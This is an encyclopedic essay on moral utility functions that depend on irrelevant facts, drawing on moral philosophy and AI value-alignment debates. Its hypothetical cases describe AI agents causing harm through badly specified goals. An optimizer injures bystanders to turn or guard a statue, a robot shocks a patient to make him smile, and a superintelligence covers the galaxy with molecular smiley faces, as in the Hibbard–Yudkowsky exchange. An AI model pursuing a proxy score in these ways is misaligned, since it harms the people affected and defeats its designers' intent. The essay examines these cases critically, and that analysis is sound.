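# Moral utility functions that make wrongness depend on irrelevant facts

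## How a moral utility function can depend on a contingent fact

A moral utility function is a rule that gives each outcome or act a number, meant to rank them by how good or right they are. If it gives one outcome a 5 and another a 3, then by that rule the first is better, and an agent who can bring about either should choose it. Moral philosophers use these functions to state theories exactly. The best-known example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever most increases benefit and reduces suffering. Designers of artificial agents use them because a machine cannot act on the bare instruction to do what is right, but it can search its options for the one with the highest score.

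According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a utility function can express any ethical system, not only utilitarianism, if the system's preferences among possible histories are complete (it can compare any two) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). A designer can even express rule-based ethics this way, by scoring each history on how many rules the agent breaks and how badly.

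In AI research, "utility" usually means whatever an agent pursues. A machine that makes paperclips has a utility function that rises with the number of paperclips, but this doesn't imply that paperclips are good. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) criticizes writers on AI for shifting between this mathematical sense and the moral one, which brings in ideas about what is valuable without argument. Calling a utility function "moral" adds the claim that its ranking is correct, so the ranking can be mistaken.

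A value specification tells an AI what to pursue, whether someone writes it by hand or the AI learns it from data. Many current specifications are rewards, numbers that an agent learns to maximize by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a growing tendency among researchers to treat moral good and evil as one more goal to write into the reward. *MoralReason* (2025), for example, rewarded one language model for choosing actions labelled as utilitarian and another for choosing actions labelled as deontological, or in line with an ethics of duties. On cases unlike those in training, agreement with the intended theory rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for the utilitarian model and from 0.207 to 0.657 for the deontological one. Training on a moral score can therefore change what a model chooses, but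 agreement with the labels doesn't show whether the score depends on the right facts.

A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise, such as which way a statue faces, who promised what to whom, or how many people live in Norway. An irrelevant fact is one that should make no difference to a given moral verdict. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone choosing between buying a plane ticket and donating to Doctors Without Borders. It is relevant to the choice that people are dying for want of a doctor, but not that the doctors have brown eyes and an average height of 179 cm. Irrelevance is always relative to a verdict, though, so the doctors' height would still matter to someone ordering their gowns.

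### Circumstances and the standard

Moral verdicts often depend on contingent facts, and usually this is reasonable. For example, pressing a button is wrong if it is wired to a bomb in a crowded building, but fine if it is wired to a doorbell. The wiring could easily have been different, and the verdict depends on it under every sensible moral theory.

The verdict changes in this case because the circumstances change, while the standard for judging acts stays the same. Let o(a, c) be the outcome of doing act a in circumstances c, so that the act's score is U(o(a, c)). Rewiring the button changes c, and so changes the outcome and its score, but U remains the same function. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* compares rightness to the number of apples on a table, where adding an apple changes the answer without changing what counting is.

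Philosophers usually illustrate this with promises. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house is obliged to turn up, but a neighbour who made no promise is not. Kagan remarks in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that this difference should not bother anyone who believes in universal moral principles, because a single principle about promises produces both results. The eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price had already made much the same point, that a promise does not change the nature of right and wrong but makes a particular act an instance of right conduct when it was not one before.

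Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, turns Price's thought into a pattern with three parts. A person ought to do A because of some fact P when (1) there is some further thing B that the person ought to do, (2) the duty to do B does not hold just because of P, and (3) P explains why doing A is a way of doing B. His example is Rachel, a student whose poetry teacher tells her to write every morning about whatever is on her mind. On Monday she is thinking about feather pillows, so she ought to write about feather pillows. On Thursday she is thinking about the smile of someone called Phil, so she ought to write about that, though her assignment is still the same. The button also fits the pattern. One ought to avoid killing people however the button is wired, and the wire explains why leaving the button alone is a way to do that. Schroeder doubts that every moral explanation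 must follow this pattern, so a fact that doesn't fit may still be relevant. When a fact does fit, we can at least understand how it affects what a person ought to do.

The standard itself can also change with some fact. Moral relativism, in the form Kagan discusses, holds that people ought to follow the code of their own society. A white lie is then permissible in a society whose code permits white lies and wrong in one whose code forbids them, even if it has the same effect on the person who hears it. On this view, the basic principles differ between societies, and they are contingent because any society might have had a different code.

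Knowing whether a moral standard shifts with the facts is not enough to tell whether it is sound, though the political philosopher G. A. Cohen came close to proposing that as a test. He argued that every principle that depends on facts ultimately rests on one that depends on none. Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, illustrates this with hitting. Hitting people is wrong partly because it hurts them, so that principle depends on a fact about human bodies. It rests on the principle that hurting people is wrong, which would hold even if blows were painless. Some philosophers reject Cohen's view. *Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* argues that even the deepest moral principles belong to a web of beliefs that includes factual ones.

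Even if Cohen is right, his result is of limited use, because any shifting standard can be rewritten as a fixed one. A relativist can say that everyone, everywhere, ought to follow the code of their society, whatever it is. That principle holds in all places and takes the local code as an input, just as a rule about harm takes the wiring as an input. In *How Insensitive* (2012), Kofman raises a related objection to Cohen, that turning a principle P which depends on a fact F into "if F, then P" is trivial. Estlund addresses this by distinguishing the facts a principle rests on from the facts it operates on, which change what the principle requires in a given case. Thomas Pogge similarly distinguishes facts mentioned inside a principle from facts that must hold for the principle to apply at all. Estlund points out that every principle operates on some facts, so an objection to what a principle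 requires must be that it operates on the wrong facts, or on the right ones in the wrong way.

### Two statue functions

Two toy functions show how a moral utility function can depend on an irrelevant fact. Let h be the number of people harmed, and let s be 1 if a certain statue faces east and 0 otherwise. The first function is U = −10h + 12s. The second is U = −10h when s = 0 and U = +10h when s = 1.

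| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed, statue not facing east | 0 | 0 |
| One person harmed, statue not facing east | −10 | −10 |
| Nobody harmed, statue facing east | 12 | 0 |
| One person harmed, statue facing east | 2 | 10 |

If the statue in the first function never moves, harming one person lowers the score by 10 points whether the statue faces west (from 0 to −10) or east (from 12 to 2). The statue adds the same constant to every option, so it doesn't change their ranking. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which represents each ethical theory by a function that scores actions and their outcomes, relies on the general fact that multiplying such a function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the same preferences. With the statue fixed, −10h + 12s and −10h are therefore the same moral view, and someone who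 tested the function only on such cases would find nothing wrong with it.

Now suppose the statue faces west and cannot be turned without injuring one bystander. Leaving it alone scores 0 and turning it scores −10 + 12 = 2, so an agent that maximises this function injures the bystander.

The agent will injure people only when the statue's value outweighs the harm. It would prefer to turn the statue without hurting anyone, which scores 12, and it will not injure two people to turn it, since −20 + 12 = −8. If the attempt might fail, injuring one person is worth it when the chance of success, p, is above 5/6, because 12p then exceeds 10. The agent will also injure someone to keep the statue facing east. If a workman is about to turn it away, stopping him by injuring him scores 2, while letting him finish scores 0.

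Only a weight of zero on the statue would stop the agent from risking injury to people in order to turn it. If the weight were 0.1 instead of 12, the agent would never injure someone for certain to turn the statue, but it would still accept any risk below one in a hundred of injuring one person. This is because a risk q of injury lowers expected utility by 10q, while turning the statue raises it by 0.1.

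Research on the incentives of artificial agents uses causal diagrams to explain this kind of problem. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) observes that an agent can gain utility by intervening on a variable only if a causal path leads from that variable to its utility. The agent's decision can influence the variable only if a path also leads from the decision to the variable. The first statue function creates a path from the statue to the score, and a statue that turns creates the path from the decision to the statue. *Agent Incentives* (2021) suggests detecting the resulting incentive by asking whether it would matter if the agent could choose its influence on the variable separately from everything else its decision affects. For the statue, that choice would make a difference of 12 points.

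The mathematics allows such a term. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a utility function can contain any number of terms. He was criticizing attempts to specify morality with one simple goal, because he worried that they would leave values out. The statue example has the opposite problem, since it includes a term that doesn't belong.

The second function gets harm itself wrong. When the statue faces east, harm raises the score instead of lowering it, so harming one person scores 10 and harming five scores 50. This is true even if the agent never moves the statue and could not reach it. The statue has no worth of its own here, since the score is 0 whichever way it faces if nobody is harmed. But the function still creates a strange incentive, because if three people will be harmed whatever the agent does, turning the statue east raises the score from −30 to +30.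 While the first function's bad incentive causes trouble when an optimiser can act on the statue, the second function gives a bad verdict even to an onlooker who only wants to know whether a past act was wrong.

The second function can be written as U = −10h + 20hs. Its last term makes the value of harm depend on the statue, whereas the first function adds up separate contributions. The resulting flip is not necessarily an error, because many moral philosophers think that moral factors interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Kagan's challenge to what he calls the Additive Assumption, the view that an act's moral status is the sum of what each factor contributes. Particularists, who doubt that morality depends on principles at all, go further and hold that a feature that counts against an act in one case may count for it in another. The encyclopedia's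 *Moral Particularism* gives the example of breaking the law, which is usually a reason against an act but is sometimes a reason for it, as when someone breaks a law in protest because it intrudes on matters it should not govern.

The same formula can describe a surgeon. Let h be the number of people the surgeon cuts open, and let s be 1 if they need the operation and have agreed to it. The function then rewards cutting people open when both conditions hold and penalises it otherwise, which is crude but not absurd. The algebra is the same as in the statue version, so the objection to that version is entirely about its dependence on the statue.

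### The charge in premises

The objection can be set out as a short argument, with F for the suspect fact:

1. The function's verdict varies with F.
2. F is irrelevant to that verdict.
3. The verdicts of a correct moral utility function vary only with relevant facts.
4. So the function is not correct.

The argument is valid and applies to both statue functions, but "verdict" in the first premise has to mean the function's ranking of the options in a choice, because adding a constant to every option's utility changes the numbers but not the ranking. We can check the premise by working out the ranking in each case of a matched pair, two cases that differ only in the fact whose relevance is being tested. For the second function, F is the direction the statue faces. The same injury ranks below doing nothing when the statue faces west and above it when the statue faces east.

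For the first function, F is the fact that pulling a lever that injures someone would also turn the statue east. F can't be the statue's direction alone, because the table shows that the direction alone changes no ranking. Suppose the statue faces west and there are two levers, each of which would injure one person, but only the first would also turn the statue east. The function assigns 2 to pulling the first lever, −10 to pulling the second, and 0 to leaving either alone, so it ranks pulling the first above leaving it alone and pulling the second below.

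Premise 3 nearly follows from the definition of an irrelevant fact as one that should make no difference. A practical designer is the most likely to resist it, and may say that the function is only a working guide and that the statue has faced west for centuries, so the second function matches −10h in every actual case. But a correct moral utility function has to rank possible cases as well as actual ones, and a powerful enough agent can create the new cases itself. Knoks and Slavkovik make a related point about people. Someone who gives to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes performs the right act but still fails to get things right.

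Defenders of a serious proposal usually dispute premise 2. Nobody will argue that the statue is morally relevant, but someone who thinks an AI should do what people want will readily admit that its verdicts change with people's wants, and will reply that wants are among the most relevant facts there are. Pointing again to the change in verdict doesn't answer this reply, because it only repeats premise 1.

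Anyone who defends putting a fact into a moral utility function also has to explain how it differs from morally irrelevant facts. Schroeder notes that most relations a person can bear to an action can't make it obligatory, and one of his examples is standing exactly 30 miles south of a piece of paper that names the action in Sanskrit. The wire differs from the paper because it determines whether people die.

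## What makes a fact morally irrelevant

A critic who accuses a function of depending on an irrelevant fact needs a way to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Philosophers have proposed several formal conditions on moral verdicts, which don't mention specific things such as harm or promises. None of these conditions excludes the statue's direction while keeping the wiring of the button, though some come closer than others. A condition that did both would settle which of these facts is relevant without any argument about ethics.

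### Supervenience

The weakest condition is supervenience. Moral properties supervene on other properties if two acts can't differ morally without also differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates this with a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement could not be right if it matched this one in every other way, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and everything that followed.

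The statue function −10h + 20hs, which turns harm into a benefit when the statue faces east, satisfies supervenience. Two acts that are alike in every non-moral way have the same h and s, so they get the same score. Any function of non-moral facts does so for the same reason, since a function gives only one value for each input. An injury that happens while the statue faces east differs non-morally from one that happens while it faces west, so the two can get different scores without violating supervenience.

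Strengthening the supervenience requirement doesn't stop wrongness from depending on irrelevant facts. Weak supervenience requires a fixed link between moral and other properties only within each possible world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, rightness could go with maximizing happiness in one world and with exemplifying virtue in another, as a brute fact. Strong supervenience rules this out because it requires the same link in every world. But −10h + 20hs is the same formula in every world, so it satisfies strong supervenience too.

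A critic could instead shrink the base, the set of properties on which moral properties depend, until it no longer includes the direction statues face. But it is hard to decide what to leave out. *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism* lets the base include properties such as being amusing to Donald Trump and being commanded by Odin, but questions whether someone who thought that these alone could make a moral difference would understand moral words. Limiting the base to what happens during the act would exclude the statue, but also any promise the agent made last week. Removing the statue and keeping the promise requires a prior judgement that only the promise is relevant.

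Supervenience also describes a pattern without explaining it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers now widely agree that it doesn't fully capture what they mean when they say one thing determines another. The bank manager's act is wrong because he stole from people who trusted him, and most other facts about that day are irrelevant to its wrongness.

### Universalizability

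The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare required moral judgements to be universalizable. Lemasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that a judgement is universalizable in Hare's sense if it commits the speaker to judging similarly anything exactly like its subject, or like it in the relevant respects. This rules out moral distinctions based on identity alone. For example, nobody can hold that Ann may lie to Ben but Ben may not lie to Ann simply because one is Ann and the other is Ben.

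A rule can be universal and still be narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* praises Hare for distinguishing universality from breadth. "Always give true evidence" is narrower than "Always tell the truth", but both are universal because neither refers to an individual.

In Hare's main example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors who don't pay. If B says "I ought to put A into prison", he commits himself to a principle about all creditors in his position, and therefore to prescribing "Let C put me into prison", which he is unwilling to do. The argument works even if B owes nobody anything, because he can imagine owing money himself.

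This gives Hare a test of relevance. Suppose B claims that A's case is special because A is left-handed. B must then consider a case in which he himself is the left-handed debtor. He may count left-handedness as relevant only if he is prepared to count it when it works against him.

Most people who cited the statue would fail this test. Someone who says that injuring a bystander is fine while the statue faces east must accept being the bystander on such a day, and few would. But they would be just as unwilling to be injured while it faced west. They fail because they dislike injury, so the test doesn't show that the statue's direction is irrelevant. And anyone devoted enough to the statue to accept the injury would pass. Hare called such people fanatics, and in 1963 he admitted that they could escape his argument.

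He later tried to close this gap by treating ideals as preferences, which count according to how many people hold them and how strongly. This leads to a form of utilitarianism that maximizes preference satisfaction, so the statue's direction would matter only as much as people cared about it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers doubted that anyone could derive such a substantive moral theory from the logic of the word "ought".

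Don Locke, whom Lemasters also discusses, thought universalizability trivial. His example is a man who claims the right to rule because people named Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule. The man has given a reason that he will apply to any namesake. Hare could reply that names are not morally relevant, but Locke objects that this brings a moral claim into a supposedly logical argument. Lemasters answers that Hare only wanted people to apply their reasons consistently and never claimed to sort good reasons from bad ones. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) does hold that nothing substantially moral follows from universalizability. This defence of Hare is fair, but it means that universalizability alone can't show that the statue is irrelevant.

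### The generalization principle

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a related rule for machines. They call alignment mimetic when a machine imitates human behaviour or opinion, and anchored when its designers tie it to intrinsic values such as honesty. One of their anchors is a generalization principle, which they say needs no moral intuitions. Under this principle, reasons that justify an act for one agent justify it for every agent to whom they apply. The agent must therefore be able to believe that everyone with these reasons acts on them.

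Their example is someone who steals a watch on open display in a shop, because he would like a new watch and can get away with taking one. They state the case in quantified modal logic, which adds symbols for possibility to the ordinary logic of "all" and "some":

- C₁(a): a wants an item that a shop has on display.
- C₂(a): a could take it without paying and get away with it.
- A(a): a steals it.

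The thief's action plan is

C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

where ∧ means "and", and ⇒ₐ means that a takes what stands on the left to justify what stands on the right. The plan is ethical only if

◇ₐ P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) )

Here ∀x means "for every agent x", P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it. So the thief must be able to rationally believe that, if everyone with the same reasons took them to justify stealing, he could still want the item, steal it and get away with it. He can't rationally believe this, because the shop would install security, which would make C₂(a) false.

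Kim and colleagues require an agent to state the most general conditions that he takes to justify the act. A thief who steals a watch, but would have taken a scarf for the same reasons, must therefore describe his plan as stealing an item. This amounts to a definition of irrelevance that needs no moral theory: a fact is irrelevant if the agent's justification doesn't use it. So the thief can't rescue his plan by adding "and the statue faces east" if he would also steal when it faces another way.

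But the definition depends on what the agent sincerely takes to be a reason. If Poindexter really believes that his name entitles him to steal, his plan passes, because it covers so few thieves that shops would not change their security. If someone sincerely believes that an east-facing statue justifies injuring bystanders, that plan passes too, because the injuries would still be possible if everyone acted on that belief. Kim and colleagues have two further principles that could rule out these plans. One forbids interfering with other agents' ethical plans without their consent, and the other concerns total welfare. But these principles exclude the statue by specifying what matters, which the generalization principle was meant to avoid.

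Any act fits many descriptions, and it may pass a moral test under one and fail it under another. In *From Principles to Practice*, O'Neill discusses this as "the problem of relevant descriptions", starting from G. E. M. Anscombe's attack on modern moral philosophy.

### Swapping people, dates and places

Another approach is to change a fact in an outcome and check whether the score changes. Let x describe an outcome, and let π swap two people in it. A function U is invariant under swapping people if U(πx) = U(x) for every outcome and every swap. For dates and places, π moves events to another day or town. Invariance differs from separability, which concerns whether people the options don't affect can change the ranking.

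Suppose U = −10a − b, where a is the number of injuries to Ann and b the number to Ben. One injury to Ann scores −10, but if we swap Ann and Ben, the injury is to Ben and scores −1. The function fails because the score changes, and it should fail if the only difference between Ann and Ben is who they are.

A function might discount injuries by 3 percent for each year of delay, so that an injury t years from now scores −10 × 0.97ᵗ. An injury today then scores −10, and the same injury in ten years scores about −7.4. Two injuries 23 years from now count for less than one today. Kim and colleagues list devaluing future generations among people's predictable ethical blind spots, and invariance over dates rules it out. If distant harms should count for less because they are less certain to happen, as a defender of discounting may argue, then their probability should lower the score, and the date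 is only a rough stand-in for it.

It is hard to decide how much to move at once. If everything happens a week later, including the statue's changes of position and the injuries, −10h + 20hs gives the same score as before. Swapping two people also leaves the score unchanged, because h only counts how many people the act harms. The score does change if we move only an injury to a day when the statue faces west. But the verdict on a borrower also changes if we move only his repayment to a day after the one he promised.

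| Rule | Swap or shift everything together | Change one fact alone |
|---|---|---|
| An injury to Ben counts a tenth as much as one to Ann | Verdict can change | Verdict can change |
| Injuring people is good while the statue faces east | Same verdict | Verdict can change |
| People ought to keep the promises they have made | Same verdict | Verdict can change |
| Parents ought to save their own child first | Same verdict | Verdict can change |

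Moving everything together detects only rules that single out a particular person, date or place. The statue rule can be detected by changing one fact at a time, but that test also flags rules about promises and parenthood.

### Contingent facts that count

It isn't obvious what a promise has that the statue lacks, since the words "I promise" are only sounds. In *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, Nieswandt presents a version of a puzzle from Hume with an invented word. Suppose that saying "I blip" before a prediction makes it an offence not to make the prediction come true. If someone asks what the offence is, the only answer is that it is going against a blip. This answer is circular and gives nobody a reason to care about blips.

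A common response is that people use promises to let others rely on them. A friend who was promised help moving house, for example, has turned down other help and is waiting with the boxes. The sounds that make up the promise are arbitrary, but the friend's reliance connects it to something that matters.

Conventions work similarly. Drivers in a country can keep left or right, and neither side is better in itself. Once everyone has settled on the right, though, a driver who keeps left will probably kill somebody. Kim and colleagues discuss places where drivers may push into traffic without waiting for a gap. Where this is the custom, pushing in passes their generalization test, because everyone already does it and traffic still flows. Drivers may also implicitly consent to the custom by driving there. A designer who uses local opinion in this way treats it as a fact about what drivers expect,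 not as an ethical principle.

They make the same distinction with a robot wheelchair that learned to keep right by observing pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did. They remark that if it had copied a jostling crowd in New York, it would have become a "demon wheelchair".

Even the statue could become relevant through a convention. If everyone in a town drove on the left while the statue faced east and on the right while it faced west, driving on the right would be wrong on some days and fine on others. The function −10h implies this without a term for the statue, because the statue's direction changes how many people the driver is likely to hurt.

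Special ties are harder to explain, because they seem to matter even when they change nobody's welfare. Suppose a parent can save only one of two drowning children, one of whom is their own, and either death would be an equal loss. The two options get the same score under −10h, but most people think the parent should save their own child. A strict impartialist will reply that who a child's parents are doesn't make drowning any worse for the child.

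People who believe in special ties can state a universal rule that all parents should save their own child first, but it is difficult to build this rule into one utility function for everyone. Suppose the function subtracts 5 points for each parent who abandons their own child, and a mother can stop two other parents from abandoning theirs only by abandoning hers. The number of deaths is the same either way. The function subtracts 5 points if she abandons her child and 10 if she stays, so abandoning her child scores higher. Most people who believe in special ties would want her to stay. To get that result, they have to give each parent a separate function with extra weight on that parent's own child.

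Some philosophers doubt that personal ties fit universal rules. Lemasters recounts Sartre's case of a French student during the Second World War who had to choose between joining de Gaulle's forces and staying at home to care for his mother. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that the student could decide what he ought to do and still allow others in his position to choose differently without blame. Locke replied that this confuses blame with wrongness, since the student may think another person chose wrongly without blaming him.

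### Moral luck

Two drivers speed past a school while looking at their phones. A child runs in front of one car and dies, and the other driver gets home without incident. The drivers differ only in whether a child ran in front of them, which neither controlled. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made such cases famous in the 1970s as examples of moral luck.

Nobody disputes that the child's death is bad, and the outcomes score −10 and 0 under −10h. The drivers' choices are also fairly easy to judge beforehand. If each driver had a one in a thousand chance of killing a child, each drive had an expected score of −0.01. People disagree about whether the driver who killed the child acted more wrongly or deserves more blame.

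Those who think the outcome is irrelevant argue that people are answerable only for what they control, and the drivers controlled the same things. Kim and colleagues take this side when they list "outcome bias" among the human errors that a mimetic machine would copy. They cite research showing that people see others' behaviour as less ethical when they dislike its outcome. The research shows how people judge, but calling this a bias assumes that the outcome is irrelevant.

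Those who think luck can matter morally reply that the driver who killed the child owes things the other driver does not, beginning with an apology to the parents. They add that a person's temper, upbringing and temptations are also largely matters of luck, so someone who ignores everything outside a person's control may find nothing left to blame. The control principle still seems right for judging how recklessly each person drove, but the death clearly affects what the unlucky driver now owes. Philosophers have not settled whether the death also affects how much blame that driver deserves, so a designer has no agreed answer to build into a moral utility function.

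### Leaving out a fact that counts

A designer who tries to keep irrelevant facts out of a moral utility function may leave out relevant ones too. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) gives the example of a rescue robot that literally follows the rule that it must not allow a human being to come to harm. It might interrupt someone who is cutting open a disaster victim's windpipe to help them breathe. A rule against vehicles in a park fails in the same way if it keeps out an ambulance. Holists about reasons, who think a feature can count for one act and against another, expect such failures to be common.

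Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, argue that classical utilitarian functions make this error systematically. They write such a function as U(s′), where s′ is the state that an action produces. Two actions that lead to the same state get the same score, regardless of who acted or what they did. According to the psychological theory of dyadic morality, people instead condemn an act more strongly the more they perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. Aliman and Kester warn that an attacker could search for cases in which U(s′) and human judgement differ. They also cite the Law of Requisite Variety, a principle from control theory that a system needs a range of responses to match the range of problems it faces.

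Aliman and Kester's alternative is Uₓ(s, a, s′), which scores the change from state s to state s′ through action a, as a perceiver x evaluates it. They add a time variable t because moral judgements also shift over time. Including the action is sensible, because a murder and a fatal accident may leave the world in much the same state. The variables x and t are harder to defend, because they make an act's score depend on who is judging it and when. The full version even includes the perceiver's bodily sensations and memories, so someone's hunger could in principle change the score of an act in another country. They simplify this by treating these inputs as constant while a person assigns scores, and they suggest regular updates, much like elections.

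They accept these variables because they want the function to model human moral intuitions. An accurate model of people's judgements needs every variable that influences them, including hunger if hunger has an effect. But a moral utility function should include only variables that bear on what is right. Their argument is good evidence that U(s′) predicts human judgement badly. To conclude that the perceiver's hunger is morally relevant, they would also have to assume that the correct verdict on an act changes whenever people's judgements of it change.

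Some designers give a machine several moral theories and weight them by credences, which add up to 1 and here represent the share of people who favour each theory. Researchers usually collect credences using simplified dilemmas, which leave out facts such as how well the machine can predict consequences in the setting where it operates. Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the credences to the context, separately for each action.

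In one example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save either insulin in the left room, on which many diabetics may depend, or an unconscious patient in the right room. Saving the insulin is better only if the blockade lasts, and the robot has too little time and computing power to predict this reliably. For the left room, one proposed formula therefore lowers the credence in utilitarianism from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises that in a duty-based theory from 0.4 to 0.8.

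Utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while the duty-based theory scores them 0 and 3. The left room's total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and the right room's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have saved the patient with the original credences, since the left room would then have scored only 0.6.

The adjustment does change the choice in another version of the case. Here the alternative to ordinary act utilitarianism is two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. The robot's limits make all the calculations unreliable, but they don't affect the rule about saving lives, which covers the right room. A second formula, which multiplies each credence by a measure of reliability and rescales the results, gives these numbers:

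| | Credence for left room | Score of left room | Credence for right room | Score of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the robot goes to the one on the right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, by which an action that every theory ranks higher should also rank higher overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate it. They regard the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, each department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the overall rate was higher for men because women more often applied to more competitive departments.

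The Berkeley analogy seems to count against Szabo and Modgil's conclusion. The figures for each department are the better guide to whether the university treated women unfairly, and they correspond to the ranking on which both theories agree. The robot's limited computing power is a good reason to distrust its forecast about the blockade, but in this calculation it raises the total for saving the patient from 1.2 to 2.61, even though neither theory's score for doing so has changed. Estlund described this as operating on the right facts in the wrong way. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents should adjust their credences by these particular formulas.

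### Whether irrelevance needs a moral theory

One might define an irrelevant fact as one that makes no difference to anyone's welfare. The statue would then be irrelevant in ordinary towns but relevant in the town that uses it as a traffic signal. But this definition builds in a large part of utilitarianism. Someone who thinks a promise to a dead friend is binding, even if breaking it would leave nobody worse off, will reject the definition.

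We can also call a fact irrelevant when the correct moral theory doesn't use it. This is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone who is still looking for the theory. It also makes the objection to a function circular, because the function is mistaken for using an irrelevant fact, and the fact is irrelevant because the correct function doesn't use it.

Still, we can judge the statue's direction irrelevant without a complete moral theory. People with very different theories can each look for a connection between it and something they think matters, such as welfare, consent or a promise. None of them will find one in an ordinary town, but all of them will in the town with the traffic signal. A workable definition is therefore that a fact is irrelevant to a verdict if it has no connection to anything that matters. Applying this definition takes some moral judgement about what might matter.

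This works less well where people disagree about whether a connection exists. Many utilitarians deny that parenthood in itself affects whom one should rescue, while most parents believe it does. Telling the parents that the tie is contingent won't help, since they already know that. The critic has to argue about parenthood itself, and will probably begin with particular cases, since people are often surer of these than of any theory.

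## Testing a proposed utility function by counterexample

A critic who argues from particular cases can test a moral utility function in five steps:

1. State the function precisely enough to compute its score for any outcome.
2. Choose a suspect fact, such as which way a statue faces or what the programmer happens to want.
3. Build a matched pair for that fact.
4. Work out how the function ranks the options in each case.
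5. Compare the rankings with considered judgement, meaning what people think once they know the details and have had time to reflect.

The function depends on an irrelevant fact if its ranking changes between the two cases while considered judgement stays the same, and it ignores a relevant fact if considered judgement changes while its ranking stays the same.

Suppose a designer wants a hospital robot to make people happy, and scores outcomes by the number of people smiling. The robot can visit a lonely patient or leave him alone. If he can smile, visiting scores 1 and leaving him alone scores 0. If a damaged nerve stops him from smiling, both options score 0, even though a visit would make him just as happy. The function then gives the robot no reason to visit. Most people would think the visit equally worthwhile in both cases, so the function depends on an irrelevant fact about a nerve.

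Another pair of cases keeps the smile the same and changes whether the patient is happy. The robot can press a button that makes the patient smile. In one case the button plays a message from his granddaughter, and in the other it sends a painful current through his cheeks. Pressing it scores 1 either way. The function works only as long as smiles and happiness occur together, which is not guaranteed.

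### Yudkowsky and Hibbard on smiles

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard made a more sophisticated proposal of this kind in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as fixed values, with human happiness as reward and unhappiness as punishment. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) with these values would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

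If the machine counts such a face as a smile, it could score higher by making these faces than it ever could by being kind to people. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, enough for 5 × 10¹⁶ faces at a million atoms each, or about six million for every person on Earth.

Hibbard thought the machine would not count smiley faces as human faces. In a message to a mailing list, Hibbard (2006) predicted that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognize human expressions more accurately than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

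Yudkowsky (2006) replied on the list that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any machine can tell a human smile from a molecular one, because the two images contain different pixels. But nothing in the pixels marks an image as a good example. Suppose the training data label three human smiles as positive, and some frowns, some cats, a boat and a car as negative. One rule that fits these labels counts only human smiles, and another also counts molecular smiley faces. The training data include no molecular faces, so the labels don't determine which rule the designers meant. A great many rules fit the labels. Yudkowsky calculates that a black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and high can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, and that the number of ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number.

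Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an old story whose source he has never found. Army researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs, half of them showing camouflaged tanks among trees. The network then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Hibbard protested that he had never proposed the army's kind of network. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake. He later added that researchers who wanted to sort photographs by weather might have been just as dismayed to get a network that detected tanks.

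The labels permit the wrong rule, but Hibbard has a good point that this doesn't show a machine would learn it. That depends on which rules its learning method favours, as Yudkowsky agrees, and a machine that already has a concept of a person may more readily learn to count only human smiles. Hibbard (2003) also pointed to babies, who begin by responding to warmth, milk and smiles and end up loving their mothers. He expected that an intelligent machine would likewise learn that human happiness involves family, freedom and friends. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

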